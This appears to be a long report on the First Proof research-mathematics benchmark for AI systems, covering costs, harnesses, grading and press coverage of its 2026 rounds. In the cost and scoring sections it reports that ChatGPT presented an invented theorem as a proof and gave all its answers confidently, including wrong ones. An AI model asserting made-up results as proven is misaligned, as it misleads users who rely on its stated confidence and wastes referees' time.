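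The missing evidence matters most for P1, and similarity alone can't supply it. *PriorProof* (2026) introduces a measure of how novel the technique in a computer-checked proof is, but warns against using its scores for plagiarism findings because they contain no evidence of provenance or intent.

Blocking the web tests more directly whether a system needs to look the paper up. Ansatz, the newer harness of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, solved P2 offline by their count, so a system may not need to. But Ansatz's newer model could have learned from Schwartz's solution to P2, which has been public since June.

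### Citations in October

In June, one of ChatGPT's ten answers and three of ProofCouncil's nine had no flagged citation problem. In October, according to the First Proof press release, referees judged the citations adequate in four of ten answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, and in seven of ten from ProofCouncil, which by then used Astra as a base model. The problems and the scoring had changed, so these figures show the improvement only roughly.

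At least three of Astra's seven correct answers had inadequate citations, as did at least two of ProofCouncil's nine. Both systems had web search, so access to the literature alone can't explain why ProofCouncil did better. Its checking procedure may have helped, but according to First Proof, ProofCouncil also used models from Anthropic and Google, and the scores don't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the models.

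## What the answers cost

The four June runs cost about $9,100 in model charges. More than half of that went to the UCLA harness, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. The table uses the costs, token counts and running times that Abouzaid and colleagues published. The cost per solved problem is the total cost divided by the number of passing answers, so it includes the money spent on failures.

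| System | Bill | Running time | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per solved problem | Share spent on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 22.9 hours | 289 million | 18.9 million | $531 | 61% |
| UCLA harness | $4,799 | 23.1 hours | 39.5 million | 20.1 million | $960 | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | About 5.8 hours | 1.05 million | 0.47 million | $23 | 50% |
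| Momus | $1,014 (estimate) | 7.8 hours | 36.9 million | 78.4 million | $1,014 | 89% |

### Where the figures come from

The costs for the first three systems are what the AI companies charged. Momus recorded only its token counts, so First Proof calculated its cost from Google's list prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. ChatGPT's 5.8 hours is the total time for replies that could have run at the same time, so a user who sent all the problems at once would have waited much less.

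Momus wrote about twice as much as the other three systems combined, but it was the cheapest harness because its tokens cost less. The UCLA and ChatGPT bills both work out to roughly $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At those rates, Momus's run would have cost about $15,000.

Most of ProofCouncil's 289 million input tokens were cached. When a program sends a model a long conversation with a little new text at the end, the AI company can reuse its earlier processing and charge less. For GPT-5.5, which is cheaper than GPT-5.5 Pro, *HarnessPro* (2026) lists $5 per million fresh input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones. More than 99% of ProofCouncil's input came from P3, P4, P5, P8 and P10, the five problems on which its GPT-5.5 coding agent did the most work, so that agent is probably the source of most of the cached text. If ProofCouncil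 had been charged the full GPT-5.5 Pro rates for everything, it would have paid about $12,000.

The bills leave out server rental, which came to less than $35 for all the runs. ProofCouncil's log has no entry for P6, so its bill also omits anything it spent on that problem before server errors ended the attempt. Development costs are excluded too. Schmitt and colleagues report spending about $213 per problem in their practice runs, or roughly $7,000 for 33 problems, more than twice the cost of the test itself. None of the figures includes the time of the mathematicians who had to read the answers.

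### Where the money went

The next table breaks the bills down by problem, with passing answers in bold.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **$49** | **$189** | **$13** | $142 |
| P2 | **$86** | **$562** | **$12** | $85 |
| P3 | **$712** | $637 | $16 | $80 |
| P4 | $951 | $208 | $10 | $79 |
| P5 | **$313** | $642 | $11 | $61 |
| P6 | No record | **$218** | **$11** | $72 |
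| P7 | **$44** | **$480** | **$13** | **$115** |
| P8 | $321 | $757 | $14 | $198 |
| P9 | **$36** | **$516** | **$8** | $81 |
| P10 | $673 | $589 | $8 | $100 |

The most expensive answer of the test was ProofCouncil's attempt at P4, Guth's problem about stretching boxes. It cost $951, and the editors rejected it. They also rejected ChatGPT's $10 answer with the invented theorem, though ProofCouncil's attempt was honest and partly new.

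Abouzaid told Scientific American that in some cases the systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges and got the wrong answer. P4 is the only case that fits. The next most expensive failure was the UCLA harness's answer to P8, at $757.

ProofCouncil spent less than $90 on each of P1, P2, P7 and P9, and all four answers passed. Its three most expensive problems were P3, P4 and P10, which together took 73% of the bill. It never accepted its own answers to these three as finished. The program stopped early when it accepted an answer and kept spending when it didn't, which is reasonable but makes hard problems expensive whether or not they get solved.

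The UCLA harness shows much less of this pattern. It spent an average of $393 on the problems it solved and $567 on the ones it didn't, and P4, the hardest problem judging by the results, was one of its cheapest. The UCLA harness spent $1,747 on the four problems that ProofCouncil finished for $215 in total.

Later experiments also suggest that, even after a long failed attempt, it is hard to predict whether continuing will produce a proof. Ansatz, the UCLA team's newer harness, used 922 million recorded tokens on the June problems in September, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, and P3 and P4 accounted for 65% of them. On P4 it used 183 million tokens without success, then another 98 million before its own AI verifier accepted a proof. On P3 it used 322 million, including a continuation of almost 27 hours, and still had only a partial answer.

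### What the harnesses bought

ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT and solved two problems that ChatGPT did not, P3 and P5. On the nine problems both systems answered, it cost about 30 times as much.

P5 looks like a bargain, since ProofCouncil spent $313 on a new proof of a result that took its authors four to five weeks. P3 is harder to value, because ProofCouncil spent $712 on a partial answer. The $1,025 for these two problems understates the cost, since nobody knew in advance which ones the harness would solve. The two full bills differed by $3,069, which bought one extra problem on the official scores, or two at about $1,500 each if ProofCouncil gets credit for P6.

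Trying plain ChatGPT first and sending only its failures to the ProofCouncil harness would have saved almost nothing, because 93% of ProofCouncil's cost went to the five problems that ChatGPT failed. The user would also have needed to know which of ChatGPT's ten proofs were wrong, and ChatGPT presented all ten confidently.

The UCLA harness is much weaker evidence that harnesses are worth their cost. It cost $4,682 more than ChatGPT and solved the same five problems. Those five cost $1,965 with the UCLA harness and $57 with ChatGPT. The UCLA harness got a better verdict on P8, but ChatGPT did better on P10 and P7, and P7 cost $13 with ChatGPT and $480 with the UCLA harness. Each system was run only once, so the UCLA harness may have been unlucky.

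These results don't show what harnesses are worth in general. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much, depending on the model. The harness's effect on the success rate also varied with the model, so a result for one pairing of harness and model didn't carry over to another. Schmitt and colleagues say they did not optimize ProofCouncil for cost. They expect that a cheaper configuration could do about as well, for example by stopping sooner or sending simple subtasks to cheaper models, but they haven't tested this.

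### Many attempts for the same money

First Proof compared one expensive run with one cheap run. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same budget. ChatGPT could have tried all ten problems 27 times for the price of ProofCouncil's run, or 41 times for the price of the UCLA run. ProofCouncil's $951 would have paid for about 95 ChatGPT attempts at P4 alone.

Making 27 attempts instead of one could greatly improve the model's chance of finding a proof. If it has a 5% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, 27 tries give a 75% chance of at least one correct proof. With a 1% chance per try, the figure is 24%. Nobody knows what the chances were for P3 or P5, because First Proof ran the model only once on each. The tries also may not be independent. On P3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness made nearly the same mistake, which suggests that GPT-5.5 Pro might have repeated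 it many times.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what to do with 27 proofs. When a question has a short answer, you can take a vote among the attempts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared voting with an AI checker that either certifies an answer or leaves the question unanswered. The checker certified answers to 35% of a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 87.6% of those answers were right. A vote among 30 attempts, with a strict threshold for agreement, answered 41% and was right on 92.7% of those, though it used 57% more tokens. So voting can compete with checking when answers are easy to compare. The study used multiple-choice questions for this reason, since even two formulas can be equal without looking alike.

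This kind of voting doesn't work for proofs. On P5, ChatGPT reached the right conclusion by relying on a misquoted theorem. A vote on the conclusion might well have given the right answer, but the user would still not have had a proof.

A person or program therefore has to check the proofs very reliably. Suppose that one of the 27 is correct, and that the checker always accepts it but also accepts one wrong proof in ten. It would accept two or three of the 26 wrong proofs along with the correct one, so an accepted proof would be correct less than a third of the time. Current checkers are probably less reliable than that on research mathematics. GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the errors that the June referees had found, even with the better method that Barkallah and colleagues tried, and ProofCouncil's critic misjudged P3 and P8.

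Human experts could check the proofs, but 27 attempts at each of ten problems would produce 270 proofs, and checking 39 was already a burden for 30 specialists. Much of the cost of a harness goes toward trying to spare people this work. How a harness compares with repeated sampling depends on how well it does this.

Computer-checked proofs avoid the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom require answers in Lean, so a program can reject wrong ones at almost no cost. They also give every model the same budget, $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems. Even with a reliable checker and this generous budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. If Astra used its whole budget, each solution cost around $10,000. The problems were chosen partly for their difficulty, so this price is a poor guide to the cost of proving ordinary lemmas.

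### Who can afford it

Sanjeev Arora, whose Princeton team entered Momus, wrote in a post titled *Sobering take-away from 1stproof (round 2)* that solving research mathematics with OpenAI's plain prompt was 10 to 40 times cheaper than with the academic teams' custom prompts. The total bills roughly agree: Momus cost 9 times as much as ChatGPT, ProofCouncil 27 times and the UCLA harness 41 times. Per solved problem, the harnesses cost about 23 to 43 times as much. Arora's figure is a fair measure of price, but it leaves out that ProofCouncil proved P5, which a single prompt would not have done in that run however much was spent on it.

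Abouzaid worries that if only the expensive systems are worth using, grant proposals will come to contain big budget lines for tokens from tech companies. "I truly believe this is an economic question," he told Scientific American. Many mathematicians need little more than a salary and a library for their research. At June prices, running ProofCouncil on ten problems a month would have cost about $38,000 a year, compared with about $1,400 for ChatGPT.

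Costs fell quickly. In October, First Proof reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven for $36. The cost per solved problem fell from $531 to about $210 for ProofCouncil, and from $23 to about $5 for OpenAI's model. But ProofCouncil's total cost was now 52 times that of OpenAI's model, up from 27 times, and each of the two extra problems it solved added about $930.

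Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey that these figures don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the models and tools also differed. According to First Proof's list of systems, OpenAI entered the standard version of Astra in October, while ProofCouncil could also call Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google. Some of the 52-fold difference is therefore the price of better or additional models.

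In its October press release, First Proof repeated Abouzaid's concern more generally, warning that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

The plain model cost $36 for ten problems, which almost anyone can afford. Cost is a barrier for the last few problems, which only the expensive system solved. Free models did not remove that barrier in October. Humanize, a harness built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

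## Comparison with the February and October 2026 rounds

AI systems solved about six of First Proof's ten problems in February, and the best system solved six or seven in June. These figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean there was almost no progress in those four months. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between public models without a harness, which solved two problems in February, five in June and seven in October.

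### The February experiment

On 5 February 2026 the organizers published ten questions along with encrypted answers, which they unlocked just before midnight Pacific time on 13 February. Each question had a human proof of about five pages or less. Anyone could try any AI system on the questions, and there was no official grading. In the founding paper, Abouzaid and colleagues say they hoped to learn how to prompt the systems, how to grade the answers and whether they had missed any leaks.

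The organizers had first tried about 20 candidate questions on public models. They wanted questions for which no model had found an earlier answer that the authors didn't know about, but they did not require the models to fail. They tested more questions than they needed because they wanted to find the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve.

On 4 and 5 February they gave the final ten to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, with one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. The AIs could produce confident proofs for every problem, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, but only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. (February's problem 9 has nothing to do with June's P9.)

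Both successes owed a lot to earlier work. Problem 9, from Joe Kileel, was a variant of a theorem he had published in 2024, though some attempts still wrongly concluded that the equations he asked for don't exist. In problem 10, Tamara Kolda asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was faster than her own method because it used an uncredited technique that she later traced to an older paper.

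The failures were much like June's. Problem 3, from Lauren Williams, asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, with rules that don't rely on the formula for that distribution. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any distribution because it uses the formula. Some attempts at problem 2 let an object depend on something it was supposed to be independent of, and so proved a much easier, well-known statement.

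There was also a leak, because Martin Hairer had once posted a very rough sketch of his proof of problem 1 on his website. ChatGPT found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof.

### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct, Howlett reports. Within a week, OpenAI withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It then claimed at least five: problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

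OpenAI's staff intervened a fair amount, though the company described its human supervision as limited. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. After experts read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The company conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

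The model was also still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved the others over the following days, so "at least five" is the combined score of several versions.

First Proof's rules said an AI should not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content." The editor's introduction to Kolda's post says OpenAI's input was strictly against these rules. This seems right for the strategies OpenAI suggested, since knowing which approach to retry can be a large part of solving a problem. Asking for clarification is closer to what a referee does, but knowing which step to ask about takes expertise.

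### Google DeepMind's entry

Google DeepMind used Aletheia, the mathematics agent that was ineligible for the June test. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). No human intervened while it produced its answers. The team emailed them to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed this.

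The six correct proofs came from two versions of Aletheia with different base models, one of which solved four problems and the other five. The team reached six by choosing the better answer to each problem, and it admits that it used its own expertise to choose. A mathematician who ran only one version would have had four or five correct proofs and would have needed to identify one or two wrong ones.

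Both versions returned nothing on the other four problems. This was deliberate, because the team thought many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy. Of the 12 answers the two versions returned, nine were correct according to most of the experts consulted.

The team recruited those experts itself, at least two for each problem, and some had ties to Google. They disagreed only about problem 8, which Abouzaid had contributed. The problem is whether a surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with four pieces meeting at every corner, always has a certain kind of smoothing. In the organizers' trial, the public models had smoothed the surface near each corner but made mistakes when joining these patches along the edges. Five of the seven experts accepted Aletheia's proof. The other two thought it incomplete, and one pointed to the step that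 extends the smoothing along the edges.

None of the seven reviewers found an error in Aletheia's proof for problem 8. They disagreed about whether it was publishable after minor revisions, which was Google's standard for a correct answer. The February round had no rule for such cases, but in June the editors gave referees one. Without problem 8, Aletheia's February total would be five solved problems.

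### Why the two sixes are different

For the February round, OpenAI initially claimed to have solved six problems, Aletheia's combined total was also six, and the Harvard Mathematics Department said the models collectively solved at least six. If the companies were right about their own answers, OpenAI and Aletheia together solved eight problems, all except 1 and 3.

The June score of "six or seven" comes from a single run of one system, ProofCouncil, which used only public models. The judges did not know which system had written the answers. The next table shows the other differences between the rounds, mostly from the comparison Abouzaid and colleagues published in June.

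| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof length | About five pages or less | At most eight pages |
| Models used in screening | GPT-5.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Problems the screening models could solve | Two of the final ten | None of the final ten |
| Storage of the questions by AI companies | Up to 30 days at OpenAI, three at Google | None |
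| Who could enter | Anyone, with any model | Four systems that used only public models |
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof |
| Time allowed | About eight days | 24 hours |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited | One run |
| Human help | Against the rules, but nobody checked | None |
| Grading | Discussion on a message board | Two or three expert referees per answer |

Almost every change made the June round harder for the AI systems. The companies' February results came from unreleased models, with human selection and, in OpenAI's case, human suggestions. ProofCouncil got a similar score without any of this, on problems that strong public models had already failed to solve.

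The fairest comparison is between public models without a harness. In the February trial, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think together solved two problems, and in June ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. If anything, this understates the improvement, because the February result is the best of several attempts by two models, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had one attempt per problem, apart from the retry on P6.

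The comparison still has flaws. In February, the people who wrote the problems judged the answers without a common scale. The June screening removed problems that the weaker GPT-5.5 could solve, while the February set included two that the models used to screen it could solve. Barkallah and colleagues write that no leading model could solve the problems in either round when they came out, which is wrong for February.

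### The third batch, October 2026

First Proof tested five systems from 2 to 5 October on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. As in June, each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, and the results came out on 14 October. The table combines First Proof's list of systems with the scores that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues quote from the official report.

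| System | Developer | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

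#### A penalty for wrong answers

Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. That threshold allows small errors that are easy to fix, so ProofCouncil's nine correct answers were not necessarily flawless.

Declining a problem scored zero. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, on average, so a system should submit only if it is more than 50% confident. The June round did not penalize guessing, and ChatGPT presented an invented theorem as a proof.

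Siege declined half the problems and got three of its five answers right. The headline count of correct answers gives it no credit for declining, since a blank answer and a wrong one both add nothing. A mathematician might well prefer Siege's five blanks to five wrong proofs that each take a day to refute. Only the total points reward declining over answering wrongly, but most people will quote the number of correct answers.

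#### Harnesses and base models

MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, although Astra was one of its base models. UCLA's June harness did at least as well as its base model. A harness can evidently make a good model worse. MerLean may have rejected correct proofs or assigned parts of the work to a weaker model, but one run can't establish the cause.

The scores that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues discuss imply that ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, on flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax. Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed, on geodesic boundaries, with an average score of 0.67. Together they solved all ten. The exact McNemar test used earlier for the June scores gives a p-value of about 0.63 for a three-to-one split, so the October results provide little statistical evidence that ProofCouncil would beat Astra on another ten problems.

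#### The open-weight system

Humanize was the first First Proof entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its submissions contained major errors. First Proof reported that the referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it about ten months behind the leaders. GPT-5.2 Pro was also one of the two models in the February trial, which makes Humanize's score of zero less surprising.

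One system's result does not show how far behind open-weight models were in general, because the harness may also have contributed to its poor performance. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027, partly to find out how open-weight systems fail.

#### The writing

Correctness improved faster than writing. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, and citations were still weak. First Proof could report this because it had begun to score exposition separately from correctness. In June, a well-written proof and a barely readable one could both pass with minor revisions.

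### Comparing all three rounds

The results of the three rounds look like steady improvement:

| Measure | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models without a harness | 2 (best of several attempts by two models) | 5 | 7 |
| Best reported result | 6 (better of two Aletheia answers) | 6, or 7 with credit for P6 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

The first row is the most useful, but its numbers are small. If each set of problems were a random sample from the same pool, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.35 for February's two against June's five, and 0.07 for February's two against October's seven. The improvement is probably real, since newer models have also improved on other mathematical tests, but First Proof alone doesn't establish its size.

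The difficulty of the problems also changed by an unknown amount. Proofs got longer from round to round, which may have made the problems harder, but page counts are a crude guide to difficulty. Running an older model on the new problems could have made the rounds easier to compare. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not among the five official systems in October. If it had tried the October set and solved five again, the improvement to seven could more safely be attributed to the newer model.

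Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey against pooling the June and October results into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Nine of the survey's authors developed or led the UCLA harness, a conflict of interest that they disclose, but the warning is still sound. Pooling would give ProofCouncil 15 correct answers out of 20, or 75%. However, its main base model changed between the rounds, and no version of it had that measured success rate.

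### The summer community experiment

On 17 June First Proof began its informal public experiment with two of the problems it had kept back. It planned to publish the solutions after a week, then release several more problems over the following weeks. Anyone could take part, and participants discussed their answers on a public message board hosted by the institute at Carnegie Mellon that later hosted the October referees.

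The October round used nearly the same format as February's, and First Proof also asked for a complete transcript of each exchange with the AI, including any human involvement, and a record of the resources used. Either would have helped in February, when nobody could tell how much of some proofs was human work. But First Proof did not formally verify that the AI had worked autonomously or that its proofs were correct, so the round could not produce a score comparable with June's.

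### Later runs on the June problems

After First Proof published the June problems and their solutions, other teams could use them. The UCLA team made the most extensive attempt, running its newer harness, Ansatz, on all ten problems from 13 to 17 September. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues count ten passes, nine of them full solutions and one a partial answer to P3.

Ansatz runs several AI agents on a problem at once, and they share a memory. One part of the memory stores statements that a separate AI verifier has accepted. It also records which earlier statements each proof relies on, so if a statement turns out to be wrong, the program can also withdraw everything that depends on it. Another part stores plans, counterexamples and dead ends, so an agent that starts hours later can see what has already failed.

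No humans graded the ten passes, which also came under looser time limits than ProofCouncil's six. In its first run, Ansatz had about six hours per problem and fully solved eight. It then worked on P3 and P4 without a time limit and solved P4. The logged time totals about 43 hours, compared with the 24 allowed in June, though the first run took only about 14.

The same study also reports seven passes for Danus (an earlier research agent), six for Codex and four for a setup called Plain. Plain passed P1, P2, P7 and P9. In June, P1, P2 and P9 were each solved by three of the four systems, and P7 by all four. These four problems seem to have been the easiest for AI in both months.

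Contamination is a serious risk in any run like this. The UCLA team blocked web access so the agents couldn't look up the published solutions, but a model may already have learned them in training. Even a vague memory of which strategy works could save an agent days of searching. The developers also had three months to study how their June entry failed, and they could have improved the harness in ways that happened to suit these ten problems.

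However, the record of the runs doesn't look like simple memorization. Ansatz's long struggle with P4 would be surprising if the model could reproduce Guth's published proof. Four simplified versions of the harness, which used the same model, all failed on that problem. The model might still have memorized something less complete.

The team's run on the October problems is a better test of Ansatz, because those problems were new. Ansatz used GPT-6 Astra with web access blocked, and its own verifier accepted its proofs of nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. The referees had found that a system built on Astra could solve all nine, so Ansatz's result is plausible, but no expert graded its proofs. Ansatz used about 83 million tokens on the tenth problem, on geodesic boundaries, without solving it.

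### AI mathematics by December 2026

By the end of 2026, AI had produced results well beyond the kind of lemma that First Proof tests. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that every polynomial map that changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on 1 August, with results on long-standing problems in fields from geometry to quantum complexity.

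The biggest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Leech and colleagues considered at least three to be at the level of a Fields Medal. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

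Academic teams were solving open problems too. In the 1980s, Robert Jamison conjectured that the trees (networks without loops) with the largest connected pieces on average are always "caterpillars," which have one central path and every other point attached directly to it. Mathematicians had checked this for trees with up to 24 points. Ansatz proved it in Lean for trees of every size. It also disproved a conjecture of Erdős about the share of numbers up to a cutoff that are divisible by at least one member of a fixed set. Erdős conjectured that, for cutoffs past the largest number in the set, the share at a later cutoff is always less than twice the share at an earlier one. Ansatz found a set for which it is more than 3.8 times as large.

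A test with ten short lemmas is still useful after results like these, because announced successes are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. First Proof could never have shown that AI was able to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, since all its problems have solutions that people already know. But the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model, a rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions, while an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported 45%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues describe 12 open problems on which they used Ansatz, and report a full solution or partial progress on every one. It is hard to say how Ansatz would do on another open problem without knowing how they chose the 12.

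The choice of problems matters just as much when the failures are public. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October but only two of the 68 in Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős test. Both tests fixed their problems in advance and reported every failure, so the gap reflects the difference between the tasks. First Proof's problems have short human proofs, but the Erdős problems were open, so nobody knew whether they had short proofs.

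A fixed set of problems also shows how often an AI's proofs are wrong. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 results and repaired 14 others by 10 October, fewer than 5% in total. In First Proof's October test, three of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers did not meet the threshold for a correct proof. OpenAI chose which results to publish, whereas First Proof graded every answer the model gave, so its test is closer to what a mathematician sees when using the model.

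## Press reports that humans beat AI

Two days after the June results came out, Nature reported them under the headline "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test." Within a week, other outlets were writing that humans had won. However, no humans took the test, and First Proof accepted only problems that came with a human proof, so a human score of ten out of ten was almost certain from the start.

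### The same scores under different headlines

Scientific American published earlier, on 10 June, with a "C–" in its headline. The article was more informative than the headline, concluding that language models were becoming useful but "deeply flawed" assistants that also produced "copious amounts of garbage" for people to sift. This conclusion was narrower than the magazine's report on the February round, which said AI was "not about to replace mathematicians."

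The comparison in Nature's headline also appears in the article's opening paragraph, where Castelvecchi wrote that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians." He gave no human score, but he explained that the researchers who supplied the problems had already solved them, so a careful reader could work out the basis for the comparison.

Moskowitz's report for Harvard is mostly about who does which work, though its subtitle, "Humans still doing the heavy lifting," sounds like a claim that humans beat AI. The humans' work included the refereeing. Srivastava added that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving questions, not for asking them or building the frameworks needed to answer them. That may be right, but First Proof tested only whether AI could solve questions.

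Other outlets led with the seven problems that at least one system had solved. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems* covered both the original proof of P5 and the failure on P4, and declared no winner. Johnson's Washington Post article, whose headline ends "Does AI mean it's over?", also began with the seven. Readers who saw only that headline or only Nature's could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same 39 answers.

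### How the claim hardened

*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) retold the Nature story in China Science Daily on 14 June, under a headline calling AI inferior to humans. It also reported that four problems were left unsolved by every system. The correct number is three, and 王 probably got four by subtracting the six problems the best system solved from the total of ten. A day later The Aperiodical (2026), a mathematics news site, summed up the result as "AI showed some progress, humans solved all problems."

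The news channel WION went further, with a story whose web address contains the words "humans score a perfect 10." Two outlets retold WION's version on 17 June, ForUA in the Ukrainian article *Штучний інтелект поступився людям у математичному тесті* (2026) and AOinform in the Russian article *Искусственный интеллект уступил людям в самом строгом математическом тесте* (2026). Both headlines mean that AI lost to people. ForUA argued that human expertise must still be stronger because professional mathematicians had already solved all the problems.

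Misra (2026), in *AI Fails Research-Level Math Test Designed To Stop Cheating*, treated the contributors' earlier work as a test score. One sentence, apparently a leftover editing note, suggests adding a chart with "the human benchmark of 10 out of 10." First Proof published no such benchmark. Misra's "final rankings" put the UCLA harness ahead of ChatGPT, as Nature had, although the two tied.

In Gulf News, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) presented human superiority as First Proof's own verdict. (That title appears when people share the link. The headline on the page is milder.) The title replaced Nature's "highly rigorous" with "world's hardest," although rigor concerns how First Proof ran and graded the test, not how difficult it was. Husain also described solving a brand-new research problem as tougher than what OpenAI had done with the old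 Erdős conjecture. If anything, the Erdős conjecture was harder, since nobody had settled it in 80 years, while First Proof's problems had short human proofs.

On 18 June, Al Bayan published *علماء الرياضيات «يهزمون» الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The headline translates as "Mathematicians 'defeat' AI," with the quotation marks around the verb in the original.

### What the organizers claimed

Abouzaid and colleagues do not conclude in the official report that humans won. Their stated goal is to provide accurate information about what AI can do in mathematical research. They compare some AI arguments with the human ones but never compare scores. In a statement that Johnson quotes, the editors wrote that the results "show genuine capability" and also reveal systematic weaknesses.

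The rivalry in the press reports had some basis. Gilbert describes "quite a bit of 'us vs them'" among the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and thought OpenAI wanted to "win." But a First Proof problem was, by definition, one that a human had already solved. So when Srivastava told a webinar before the June results that he didn't know what the outcome would be, he could only have meant the outcome for AI.

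### A human score fixed in advance

Mathematicians sent First Proof problems they had solved, so the human score of ten out of ten leaves out the problems they tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom criticize company announcements for the same omission, calling them a numerator without a denominator. The selection also worked against AI, because the April screening removed problems that the screening models had solved.

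A test could also be built from problems that AI had solved and mathematicians had not. In its practice runs, ProofCouncil completely solved five problems that mathematicians had submitted as open. On a test of those five, ProofCouncil would score five and the mathematicians zero, but it would be just as silly to report that AI had outperformed humans.

Under First Proof's method, AI can at best tie the "human score". By that standard, it tied in October, when, according to First Proof, at least one system solved each of the ten new problems.

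That comparison pools the AI systems, which is fair because the human score is pooled too. About 20 people produced the ten June proofs, and only Schwartz and Guth seem to have worked alone. All of these people worked in their own fields, on questions they had chosen, and nobody asked any of them to try the whole set. The matching AI score for June is therefore seven, the number of problems that at least one system solved, not ProofCouncil's six.

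The authors also had no deadline, while each AI system had 24 hours for all ten problems. Authors reported their working time for five problems (P1, P4, P5, P6 and P7), and only P7 took less than a day. ProofCouncil solved three of those five in its 24 hours and missed a fourth because of server errors. This comparison isn't fair either, because the authors weren't trying to work quickly and spent some of their time finding the right statement to prove.

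The humans' perfect ten is doubtful because the human answer to P3 is only partial. The human proofs also were not graded on the scale that First Proof used for the AI answers.

### What Nature's headline gets right

Specialists had proofs of P4, P8 and P10, but none of the four AI systems produced an acceptable proof of any of them. Human referees also caught mistakes that the systems' own checks had missed, such as an unsupported claim in ProofCouncil's answer to P8.

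The claim in the subtitle of Castelvecchi's article that AI systems "still fall short of top human expertise" is therefore fair if it refers to the profession as a whole. Mathematicians had collectively proved things that these systems couldn't prove in a day. But a typical mathematician, or even a very good one, would not necessarily have beaten ProofCouncil on the same ten problems. ProofCouncil passed in six fields, from computability theory to random heat equations, and it is hard to think of anyone who could do that in 24 hours.

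### The "C–"

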